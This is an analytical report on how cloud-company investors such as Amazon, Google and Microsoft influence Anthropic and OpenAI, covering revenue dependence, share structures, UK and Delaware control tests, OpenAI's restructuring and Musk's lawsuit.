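Amazon, Google and Microsoft also control marketplaces through which business customers buy Claude. These marketplaces brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023. Lichtenberg, citing the final prospectus, reports that their share was about 44% from January to September 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of that year. Together with Anthropic's revenue for each period, these figures imply a share of about 40% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces may have started to decline.

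Amazon and Google keep a fee on each sale of Claude they make. Reuters calculated from a draft of the prospectus that these fees came to about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents per dollar of sales, as 龙 relayed in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The two companies also collect payments on Anthropic's behalf. At the end of 2025, 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic was due through them, and a dispute with either could have delayed payment.

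This dependence can affect Anthropic's prices and how it sells. If it offered large discounts to customers who bought directly, a cloud company might promote its own models more heavily in response. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate", so they would probably notice the discounts. But a cloud company that discouraged its customers from buying Claude would lose fees, and some customers might move to one of the other two clouds.

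### What investors learn

FTC staff found that at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information with its investor. One investor also received weekly revenue trends and news about the lab's customers. Another described its partnership internally as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI developers would need from its data centres.

Several partnerships gave the investor access to the lab's core technology, in some cases with rights to test it or sell products based on it. At least one let the companies place employees in each other's teams, and a company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. One investor saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. An investor planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and one of the five companies wrote of the risk that investors might be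 "cloning" their partners' research.

An investor can give up its board seat and still learn about an AI lab's work. An investor's engineer who spends most of the week with the lab's researchers is likely to learn more about its methods than a director who reads the board papers. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, a spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI.

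An investor can use such knowledge when it negotiates its next contract with the lab. If Amazon knows how much computing power Anthropic will need and how much money Anthropic has, it can judge how high a price Anthropic would accept. Anthropic may also decide not to share an unfinished product with a partner that could copy it, even if the partner's engineers would have improved it.

The labs gain from the exchange too. Investors' engineers fix faults that hold up the labs' work, and the investors adapt new chips to the labs' models. Any large cloud supplier also needs some of the information, such as demand forecasts, but the investors' access to revenue figures and training methods goes well beyond that need.

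Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the conflicts of interest from its partners' several roles are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Cloud companies might prioritize their own computing needs, or those of other labs they have invested in, and what they learn about Anthropic could help their competing products. A prospectus has to describe what might go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a partner has done any of this. Zinner also notes that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has put pressure on Anthropic.

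### What non-voting stock removes and what it leaves

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote on the three directors whom shareholders elect. They give up less influence than this suggests, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and can decide the result alone. All Class A holders share the other 49.9%, so Amazon and Google would each have about 7% if their holdings had the same votes as other shares.

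Amazon and Google's lack of votes would matter more if the founders' special share lapsed. If the two companies had ordinary votes, they would then have up to 28% of the vote for those three seats, enough to influence a close election.

Besides their claim on profits, Class N holders can still sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose, because Delaware bases the minimum holding for such suits on shares, not votes. Amazon and Google each own several times the required 2%. Suing a customer and partner would be drastic, but the directors know that either company could do it.

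Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's rescue of Apple in 1997. Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple shares, and under the same agreements Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on its computers. Microsoft influenced an important product decision through a contract, without a vote.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic, although it can convert its loan notes into shares only while its stake is no more than 12%. This cap applies only to conversion, so Amazon does not have to sell shares when its stake is above 12%.

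The two percentages probably also use different share counts. Zinner reports that some of Amazon's notes converted when Anthropic listed, which would be hard to explain if the contract's 12% were measured in the same way as the 14.6%. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the roughly 13.3 billion shares in existence, but they would be 12% of about 16.2 billion. The contract's total might be that high if it includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees and noteholders.

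If Amazon converted all its remaining notes, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic. The extra shares would be worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price. Amazon could have waived the cap on its stake for the listing but chose not to. The cap therefore seems to serve Amazon, perhaps by helping it argue that it does not control Anthropic. Anthropic cannot rely on the cap to keep Amazon's stake small. Even after a full conversion, Amazon would have no ordinary votes.

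### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI once excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's board determined when the company had achieved it. The directors could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's most valuable future models, so Microsoft had a strong reason to care who sat on the board.

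Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract in an agreement they announced with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, but would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods only until 2030 or the panel's verification, whichever came first. The companies amended the contract again in April 2026.

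| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, exclusive until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Its service for developers only on Azure until AGI, except to US national security customers | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, whether or not OpenAI achieves AGI, up to a total limit |
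| Supply of computing power | $250 billion commitment to Azure, no right for Microsoft to match other offers | Microsoft remains the main cloud partner |

The amendment gave OpenAI more freedom over where it sells and made Microsoft's income less dependent on decisions about AGI. The rule that products launch first on Azure can still affect release dates, much like the equal-treatment terms that the FTC staff found. The rule does not apply if Microsoft cannot provide the necessary technology and chooses not to, so Microsoft should not be able to block a product by being unprepared.

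Neither public summary of the terms gives Microsoft a right to choose or reject directors. The choice of directors is less urgent for Microsoft than it was in November 2023, because its long licence means a new board could not simply withdraw the models that Microsoft's products depend on. Microsoft still has reason to care who the directors are, because a future board could give new computing contracts to Amazon or Oracle.

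OpenAI now has large suppliers besides Microsoft. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed computing contracts, about a third of which is the October 2025 commitment to Azure. Oracle's contract is larger, at about $300 billion. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how easily its board could reduce the Azure commitment.

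## When influence over a lab counts as control

Accountants, merger regulators and judges apply different thresholds for when an investor's influence over a company is large enough to matter. An investor that meets the lowest threshold has to report its own profits differently, and one that meets the highest owes a fiduciary duty to the other shareholders.

### Significant influence in American accounting

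Under American accounting rules, an investor has *significant influence* if it can affect a company's operating and financial policies but cannot control them. The rules presume that an investor with at least 20% of the voting stock has significant influence and that one with less does not, but evidence can rebut either presumption. Signs of influence include a board seat, large transactions between the investor and the company, and the company's dependence on the investor's technology. If a small group of majority owners runs the company without regard to the investor's views, that is evidence against significant influence.

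An investor with significant influence over a company generally uses the *equity method*, adding its share of the company's profit or loss to its own. Other investors usually record changes in the value of their shares. In the three months to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion under the equity method. Anthropic was also losing money, but Amazon, which did not use the equity method for Anthropic, reported a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on its investment that quarter.

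These accounting choices are limited evidence of influence. Until October 2025 OpenAI's business was a limited liability company, and accountants often apply the equity method to stakes of only 3% to 5% in such companies. Microsoft kept using the method after the business became a corporation, which is better evidence of its influence. Amazon held loan notes and preferred stock in 2025, and the equity method often does not cover these, however much influence the holder has. Amazon has held common stock since the listing, so its accountants now have to decide whether it has enough influence for the equity method to apply.

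### Material influence and de facto control in the UK

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews deals that bring two businesses under common ownership or control. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is *material influence* over a company's commercial policy. *De facto control* is the ability to determine that policy without a majority of the votes. A *controlling interest* generally means more than half of the votes.

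Commercial policy includes strategy, budgets, major investments and the appointment of senior managers, according to guidance that the CMA updated in December 2025. An investor that can affect these decisions has material influence, even if it has never done so. More than 25% of the votes is likely to be enough, because it generally lets the holder block special resolutions at a British company. A smaller stake is unlikely to be enough without other factors, and the CMA has rarely found material influence below 15%. The right to appoint a single director or observer is also unlikely to be enough by itself.

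A supply contract can create material influence if the company buys most of an important input from the investor and the investor could threaten to stop supplying it over a disagreement about policy. This is more likely if the company cannot easily buy the input elsewhere. An investor can also have material influence without making a threat, since the CMA may consider whether the company avoids certain strategies to prevent conflict with the investor.

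De facto control has no fixed shareholding threshold. It is likely if the investor in practice controls more than half of the votes cast at shareholder meetings. An investor's expertise can also contribute to control if the company follows the investor's advice more than the size of its shareholding would seem to warrant.

A finding of material influence or de facto control lets the CMA investigate a deal but doesn't make the deal illegal. The CMA can investigate only if the business or the parties' combined share of supply in the UK is large enough, and no more than four months have passed since the deal took place or became public. It can then block or change a deal that would substantially reduce competition. If an investor moves from material influence to de facto control, that can count as a new deal for the CMA to review.

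In January 2026 the British government proposed a closed list of the factors that can establish material influence. Davis Polk's *Major Changes to UK Merger Control Proposed* predicts that the CMA would keep wide discretion, because the factors would remain broad. Mondaq's *Refining the UK Competition Regime* adds that the CMA could still have investigated the AI partnerships under the new rules.

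### The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA opened its inquiry in December 2023 because of Microsoft's part in Altman's return. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA agreed, but it was years too late to review the 2019 change, so it asked only whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

OpenAI changed its position during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these possible sources of influence. The CMA blacked out most of the details. OpenAI had a reason to play down Microsoft's power at first, but around September 2024 it was seeking better terms from Microsoft and so had a reason to stress that power.

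The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) examines three sources of influence, beginning with money and governance. Most of Microsoft's formal rights were ordinary investor protections. The 2019 and 2021 agreements also let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include this right. In practice, Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised funds from other investors and borrowed from banks.

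The CMA also examined the crisis of November 2023 and concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to Microsoft. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also pressured the board. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors. The CMA found that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was "not decisive", but redacted the passage that follows. The CMA had read internal documents from both companies, so its conclusion deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

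The second source of influence was computing power. Microsoft's exclusive supply let it put pressure on OpenAI and made it harder for OpenAI to work with some companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced part of its exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA thought this reduced OpenAI's dependence but that Microsoft could still use computing power "to exert a high degree of influence".

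Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were the third source of influence. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the published text does not establish that Microsoft stopped it. But OpenAI also acted with some independence, launching a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's business customers and connecting ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as Microsoft's storage service.

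The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided on 5 March 2025 that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's commercial policy. The CMA therefore had no new deal to review. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power, so it might have reached a different result before those changes. The CMA also stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of harming competition.

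### The decisions on Google, Amazon and Anthropic

The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google had not acquired even material influence over Anthropic. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) supplies some of the names missing from the FTC's study. A side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022 gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA learned of this right only in April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon.

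The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) thought Google's consultation rights alone were unlikely to give it material influence over Anthropic, because other investors had the same or similar rights and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Google had no votes and no right to a board seat. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had worked at Google. Anthropic also had several sources of money and computing power, with Amazon as its main cloud provider. The companies' internal documents showed a lot of contact, mostly technical, and the CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google on commercial policy.

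The CMA closed the Amazon case in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) bases the closure on the companies' size. Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million threshold then in force, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25% in the UK. Amazon had consistently denied having material influence, but the decision does not support that denial, because the CMA thought Amazon's consultation rights and its computing and distribution agreements could in principle contribute to such influence.

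The turnover threshold is now £100 million, and Anthropic has almost certainly passed it or soon will. A new inquiry would then depend on whether and when Amazon acquired material influence over Anthropic. If Amazon acquired it through the original partnership, the CMA would face the same time limit as with Microsoft.

Many merger laws, including the European Union's, apply only at a higher level of control than the British one. Willkie's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) describes this higher level as "decisive influence". In a June 2024 speech, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said that the European Commission had reviewed whether Microsoft had acquired lasting control of OpenAI and concluded that it had not. This is compatible with the CMA's finding, because European merger law has no lower category like material influence. The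 Commission continued to examine exclusivity terms under its separate rules on anticompetitive conduct.

### A controlling stockholder in Delaware

Delaware law is concerned with whether a shareholder has enough power over a company to owe the other shareholders a fiduciary duty. Since March 2025 a *controlling stockholder* has been someone who meets one of three conditions, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) sets out:

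- They own or control a majority of the votes in director elections, or in the election of directors who hold a majority of the board's votes.
- They have the same power over the choice of directors through a contract or in some other way.
- They hold at least one-third of the votes and can exercise managerial authority over the business, which together give them power equivalent to a majority owner's.

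If a controlling stockholder has an interest in a deal with the company, a court may require proof that the deal was entirely fair. As with a director's conflict, approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by the disinterested stockholders can usually remove that requirement. A deal that takes a listed company private needs both approvals to remove it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (2025).

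If Amazon were Anthropic's controlling stockholder, the two companies' next computing contract would need one of these approvals or have to survive a challenge to its fairness. As an ordinary stockholder, Amazon can bargain for the best terms it can get.

Before 2025, Delaware's judges disagreed about how to decide whether a shareholder without a majority controlled a company. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2026) divides them into two schools. Judges in the functional school considered every source of influence over a company and could find control at fairly low levels of ownership. Those in the formal school focused on control of the board through shares, and in practice expected a holding of at least one-third.

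Two cases show how a court might treat a platform investor's contractual power over a lab. In *KKR Financial* (2014), the investment firm KKR owned less than 1% of a company but ran its daily business under a management contract. The Court of Chancery held that KKR was not a controlling stockholder, because shareholders had not shown that it could control the board's decisions. In *Basho Technologies v. Georgetown Basho Investors* (2018), the same court found that a venture capital investor had control over a software company's funding round. The investor had used its contractual veto rights to block other funding until the company had to accept its terms.

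The 2025 definition largely adopts the formal view. Its supporters had criticised the functional approach as a novelty, but that approach dates to the 1920s and 1930s, according to another post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026). Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose work shaped the modern study of corporate ownership, thought someone might control a company without owning any shares.

*Influence Without Control* (2026) argues that the amendments let investors plan for whether they will count as controlling a company. An investor with less than a third of the votes can now try to persuade managers, campaign for its own director candidates and have limited representation on the board without taking on a fiduciary duty. Some law professors think judges can still apply the older case law alongside the new definition, but the Harvard forum's article on controlling stockholders firmly rejects that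 reading. If the professors are right, a dependent lab's other shareholders might still be able to bring a case like *Basho*.

### Two investors under four tests

The table shows how the tests apply to the investors' positions in late 2026. The answers marked "probably" are inferences from the known stakes and contracts, not rulings.

| Test | Microsoft in OpenAI | Amazon in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
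| Significant influence | Yes. Microsoft uses the equity method, owns about 27% and has large supply and licensing deals with OpenAI. | Uncertain. Amazon has no ordinary votes and the founders hold a majority, but Anthropic depends partly on its chips and cloud. |
| Material influence | Probably yes. The CMA found a high degree of it in March 2025, though OpenAI has more suppliers now. | Uncertain. The CMA left the question open. The stake is non-voting and Anthropic has other suppliers, but its commitment to Amazon has grown to $110 billion. |
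| De facto control | Probably no. The CMA found none in 2025, and OpenAI has since gained more freedom to buy and sell elsewhere. | Probably no. Nothing public suggests that Amazon can determine Anthropic's policy. |
| Controlling stockholder in Delaware | No. Microsoft owns less than one-third, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. | No. Amazon has no vote in director elections. |

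The tests differ most clearly on Microsoft, which has influence under accounting rules and the CMA's test but is an ordinary shareholder under Delaware law. Each test serves a different purpose. Accounting rules are meant to give Microsoft's shareholders an accurate picture of its results. The CMA needs a low threshold so that it can examine a partnership before it harms competition, and meeting that threshold has little consequence for an investor if the partnership proves harmless. Delaware's threshold is higher because a controlling stockholder has continuing duties and may have to defend its deals in court.

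Control under Delaware's test also does not depend on ownership. The OpenAI Foundation is a controlling stockholder because of its power over OpenAI's board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably is too, for the same reason, although it has no financial stake. Both bodies are meant to protect the labs' missions from investors.

### Dependence and bargaining power

Critics object that such tests cover votes and formal rights but not the power an investor has over a lab that depends on it. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) makes a version of this argument about Delaware. Another section of the state's corporate law, 122(18), lets a company give a shareholder extensive authority over its decisions by contract, but the 2025 definition focuses on the power to elect the board. A lab could, for example, promise not to replace its chief executive or sign a new cloud contract without the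 consent of an investor with 20% of the votes. That right would not make the investor a controlling stockholder, even though the investor could use it to block two of the board's most important decisions.

The objection is weaker against the other tests. American accountants consider technological dependence, and the CMA found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence through computing power even though it had no seat on OpenAI's board. The CMA also looked at how Microsoft used its rights, as well as what they were. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of these rights as leverage over the proposed restructuring. The CMA classed that right as an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft might have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

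The usual reply is that a supplier's bargaining power is not control. A large supplier can charge high prices or refuse to serve a customer, and the customer will plan with that in mind. If this were control, many companies would owe duties to their customers' shareholders, and some might stop investing in young firms that depend on them. British law accepts much of this argument. In a 2013 case involving Eurotunnel, which operates the Channel Tunnel, the Competition Appeal Tribunal held that economic dependence, exclusivity and close relations amount to material influence only if they let the supplier influence the customer's strategic decisions.

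For AI labs, it makes sense to draw the line between using bargaining power and influencing policy. If Amazon charges Anthropic more because chips are scarce, it is using bargaining power. If it supplies scarce chips only if Anthropic drops a product or turns down a director, it is influencing Anthropic's policy. The difference is hard to see from outside because a lab may drop the product before anyone states the condition.

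The British test also requires a deal. If a shortage left Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI with no computing power to spare for Anthropic, Amazon would gain much more influence over the company without buying more shares or signing a new contract. The CMA might then have no new transaction to review.

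## The argument that investors shape governance to their own advantage

An investor can influence a lab without harming it, and none of the legal tests for control measures harm to a lab's mission. Critics of the platform investors think the harm is real. Musk's lawyers, the former FTC chair Lina Khan and a coalition of nonprofits have each made part of the case. Put together, it has four premises:

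1. Investors' interests diverge from the lab's mission.
2. Investors have the means to influence the lab's governance.
3. They have used those means.
4. The resulting governance favours the investors over the mission.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. For example, an investor might have both a motive and the power to reshape a lab's governance and still lose to a founder or a regulator.

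### Motives and means

The difference in interests is easiest to see at OpenAI, which its founders set up as a charity. Microsoft and other backers would not donate the billions of dollars it needed, as Fortune (2025) explains. They wanted a financial return, so OpenAI created its for-profit arm to offer them one.

Accounting rules can add a shorter-term motive. Hera Hyeonseo Lee, in an analysis relayed by Tech Policy Press, points out that cloud companies can count a rise in the value of their shares in AI companies as income. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's gains on its stakes in private companies at $62.9 billion from January to September 2026, mostly from Anthropic. If Anthropic's board announced a long pause for safety reasons and its share price fell, Amazon's profits could fall too.

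OpenAI's lawyers answer that its mission depends on investors' money. In The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), Sarah Eddy, who defended OpenAI against Musk, said the mission "would not be feasible without the support of for-profit partnerships". Investors' interests and the mission align on most decisions, since a lab that cannot pay for computing power cannot develop AI, safely or otherwise. They conflict on a smaller number of decisions, such as whether to hold back a profitable model, and OpenAI kept a charity in control for those decisions.

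An investor can also act against its partner lab without acting against the lab's mission. The Monexus (2026) relays a Reuters report from June that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic's models with US officials before the government announced a crackdown on the lab. A headline in The Information, *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, attributes the concerns to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. It is unclear whether the concerns were about safety, business or both. If Jassy was worried about safety, Amazon risked the value of its stake in Anthropic to pursue a goal that Anthropic shares.

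The evidence that investors have the means to shape governance is stronger. Microsoft acknowledged to the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, and the FTC's study found consultation rights and exclusivity terms in the early partnerships. Nadella replied at the trial that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). Microsoft could have had influence without control, and the argument requires only influence.

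Investors have weaker means of influence at Anthropic, which has three large cloud suppliers. While Khan was at the FTC, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of OpenAI's GPT-4, while Amazon and Google had no such access to Anthropic's models. A company that holds the weights can run the model without the lab's help, so it is in a better position if the two have a dispute.

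### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

The best evidence that investors used their power comes from two funding rounds. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. News outlets reported that the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. At the end of March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

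These terms tied money to a change in OpenAI's structure. They are better evidence of investors' influence than Microsoft's objections to two board candidates in 2023, because Microsoft stated no consequence for ignoring those objections and they may have had no effect.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation and do charitable work, but would no longer control it. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. SoftBank still paid in full. Either its condition had never required the nonprofit to give up control, or SoftBank decided not to insist on it.

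SoftBank's deadline may even have helped the attorneys general. OpenAI could not safely restructure over their objections, and each month of delay brought it closer to losing up to $20 billion. That gave it a strong reason to accept their conditions on safety and on the Foundation's powers.

These rounds are difficult to use as evidence against the platform investors, partly because most of the money came from elsewhere. Microsoft contributed $750 million to the October 2024 round, about 11% of the total. Thrive and SoftBank wanted shares with no limit on their value, as any financial investor would, and neither was trying to keep Amazon or Google away from OpenAI. Microsoft had separate leverage because OpenAI needed it to agree to exchange its old rights for shares in the new company.

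The other difficulty is that OpenAI's managers had wanted a similar change for years. Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), quotes private notes that Greg Brockman wrote in 2017. In September he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a social purpose. Both notes predate Microsoft's first investment, in July 2019.

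In February 2022, more than two years before the October 2024 funding round, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", the risk that a charity breaks tax law by enriching private parties. Altman may have been anticipating what investors would want, but on this evidence they were pushing for a change he had already proposed.

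### What investors gained and what the Foundation kept

Investors gained most from the end of the limits on their returns. The January ruling gives Microsoft's:

| Investment | Amount | Most that Microsoft could receive |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025 |

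Microsoft's three caps add up to $92 billion, the return that Brad Smith projected to its board in 2023. By the restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, so the caps could have cost it a lot of money. But the largest cap was already rising by 20% a year, a rate that would double it in less than four years, before OpenAI abolished it.

Before OpenAI's restructuring, the nonprofit would receive only what was left after the other owners had reached an overall profit cap "north of $250 billion". Since the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has owned a share of the business, initially 26%, without having to wait for others to reach a cap. The table compares the two arrangements, assuming a cap of exactly $250 billion and no change in the Foundation's 26%.

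| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | Nothing | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

On these assumptions, the Foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI pays out less than about $338 billion (250 divided by 0.74), and worse if it pays out more. The restructuring thus protected the charity in case OpenAI succeeded only modestly, but moved much of the gain from enormous success to investors and employees. OpenAI had designed the cap for enormous success, since its founders thought very powerful AI might produce more wealth than any investor should own.

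The real difference is smaller than the one in the table. Microsoft's rising limit and any returns promised to new investors would have raised the overall cap. If the cap had reached $740 billion, the Foundation would have been better off with 26% of any total value up to $1 trillion. The Foundation's warrant could also bring it more shares if the share price rises enough. If the cap had stayed, OpenAI might never have raised enough money to become so valuable.

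The Foundation gave up much less control than money. It still appoints the whole board of the business, so Microsoft appoints no directors, and under the attorneys general's conditions its safety committee can halt a release. If investors had designed this arrangement for their own benefit, they would probably not have left a charity with the power to dismiss the whole board.

The claim that the resulting governance favours investors over the mission is therefore the weakest of the four premises. Critics can answer that formal powers matter little if the people who hold them are reluctant to use them, and most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. They would need a case in which the directors gave up something the mission required because an investor wanted them to, and no such case has become public.

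The evidence on Anthropic is also mixed. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of slowing the development of the most advanced models only weeks before the company filed to sell shares. A chief executive under investors' control would have had good reason to delay the essay. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out most of this slowdown unless other labs take part, and thinks it plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. Competition from other labs could explain that reluctance just as well as pressure from Amazon or Google.

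### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Musk's lawsuit came closest to testing in court whether an investor had helped turn a lab away from its mission. He argued that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust by moving OpenAI's staff and technology into a for-profit business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them.

Under California law, Microsoft is liable for aiding and abetting only if it knew that the others were breaching a duty and gave them substantial help. In January 2026 Microsoft asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the claim for lack of evidence that it knew. She refused, citing "considerable evidence" that a jury could weigh.

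That evidence included a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge also cited notes from an October 2020 Microsoft meeting. They contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", apparently about OpenAI, and a remark by Nadella that the company should think through Musk's perspective.

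Microsoft argued in its defence that nobody had told it of any conditions on Musk's donations. One of its lawyers, Jay Jurata, told The American Lawyer that the company had done extensive checks before investing and found none. Nadella testified that Musk, who had his phone number, did not call to object at any of three major stages of the partnership.

After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question on the verdict form. They did not need to consider the separate question about Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have rejected it, but she accepted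 it at once and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk's early complaint about an investor's influence over OpenAI helped to defeat him in court. In September 2020 he wrote on Twitter that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". He had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust after he knew or should have known about it, but he first sued in 2024. Microsoft's lawyer ended his closing speech by telling the jury to remember the tweet, which was evidence that Musk had waited too long to sue.

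The verdict did not determine how much influence Microsoft had, because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline. A ruling on the claim that Microsoft aided a breach of duty might not have settled the question either. An investor could knowingly help a charity's managers breach their duties just by sending them money, without influencing any decision. It could also influence the choice of directors without anyone breaching a duty.

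Musk said he would appeal and called the result a "calendar technicality" (The Decoder, 2026). By 22 May he had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal before the rest of the case was over, and OpenAI had opposed the request. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date on which someone learned of a breach is a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on such questions. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought a successful appeal on a time limit would be very rare.

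The trial did not cover several of Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. One relies on the federal law against acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. To rule on that claim, a court might have to examine the companies' partnership, but OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss Musk's remaining claims.

### Founders and managers as the real power

A rival explanation is that founders and managers run the labs and investors mostly fund their decisions. At OpenAI, the notes from 2017, the plan from 2022 and the rewards that managers received all support this explanation. Musk's lawyers put Brockman's stake at $30 billion, so he had as much reason as any investor to want the cap removed.

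Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Altman selected OpenAI's current board. The claim is in Gioino's own words, within an account of the views of Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School. Fried is quoted as saying that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

Gioino's sentence is overstated. Altman negotiated the three-person board of November 2023 with the directors who had fired him, and one of them, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Since then, the sitting directors have formally chosen new members. But Altman has outlasted everyone who voted against him except D'Angelo, and the directors who joined later knew what had happened to their predecessors.

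Anthropic's founders hold formal power over the company. Mowshowitz concludes from its filing that they will largely run it indefinitely through their Class F share, and that the Trust will take over only once enough of them have left. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) also put the founders' control first in their headline about the filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote against the founders.

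This explanation accounts for who makes the decisions better than for why they make them. OpenAI's founders turned to a for-profit structure partly because they expected to need more capital than donors would give. A founder with a majority of the votes still needs computing power, and an investor who supplies it has to persuade only that founder, not a whole board. When Altman asked Nadella which directors would be acceptable, Altman's power over the board also gave Microsoft a way to influence it.

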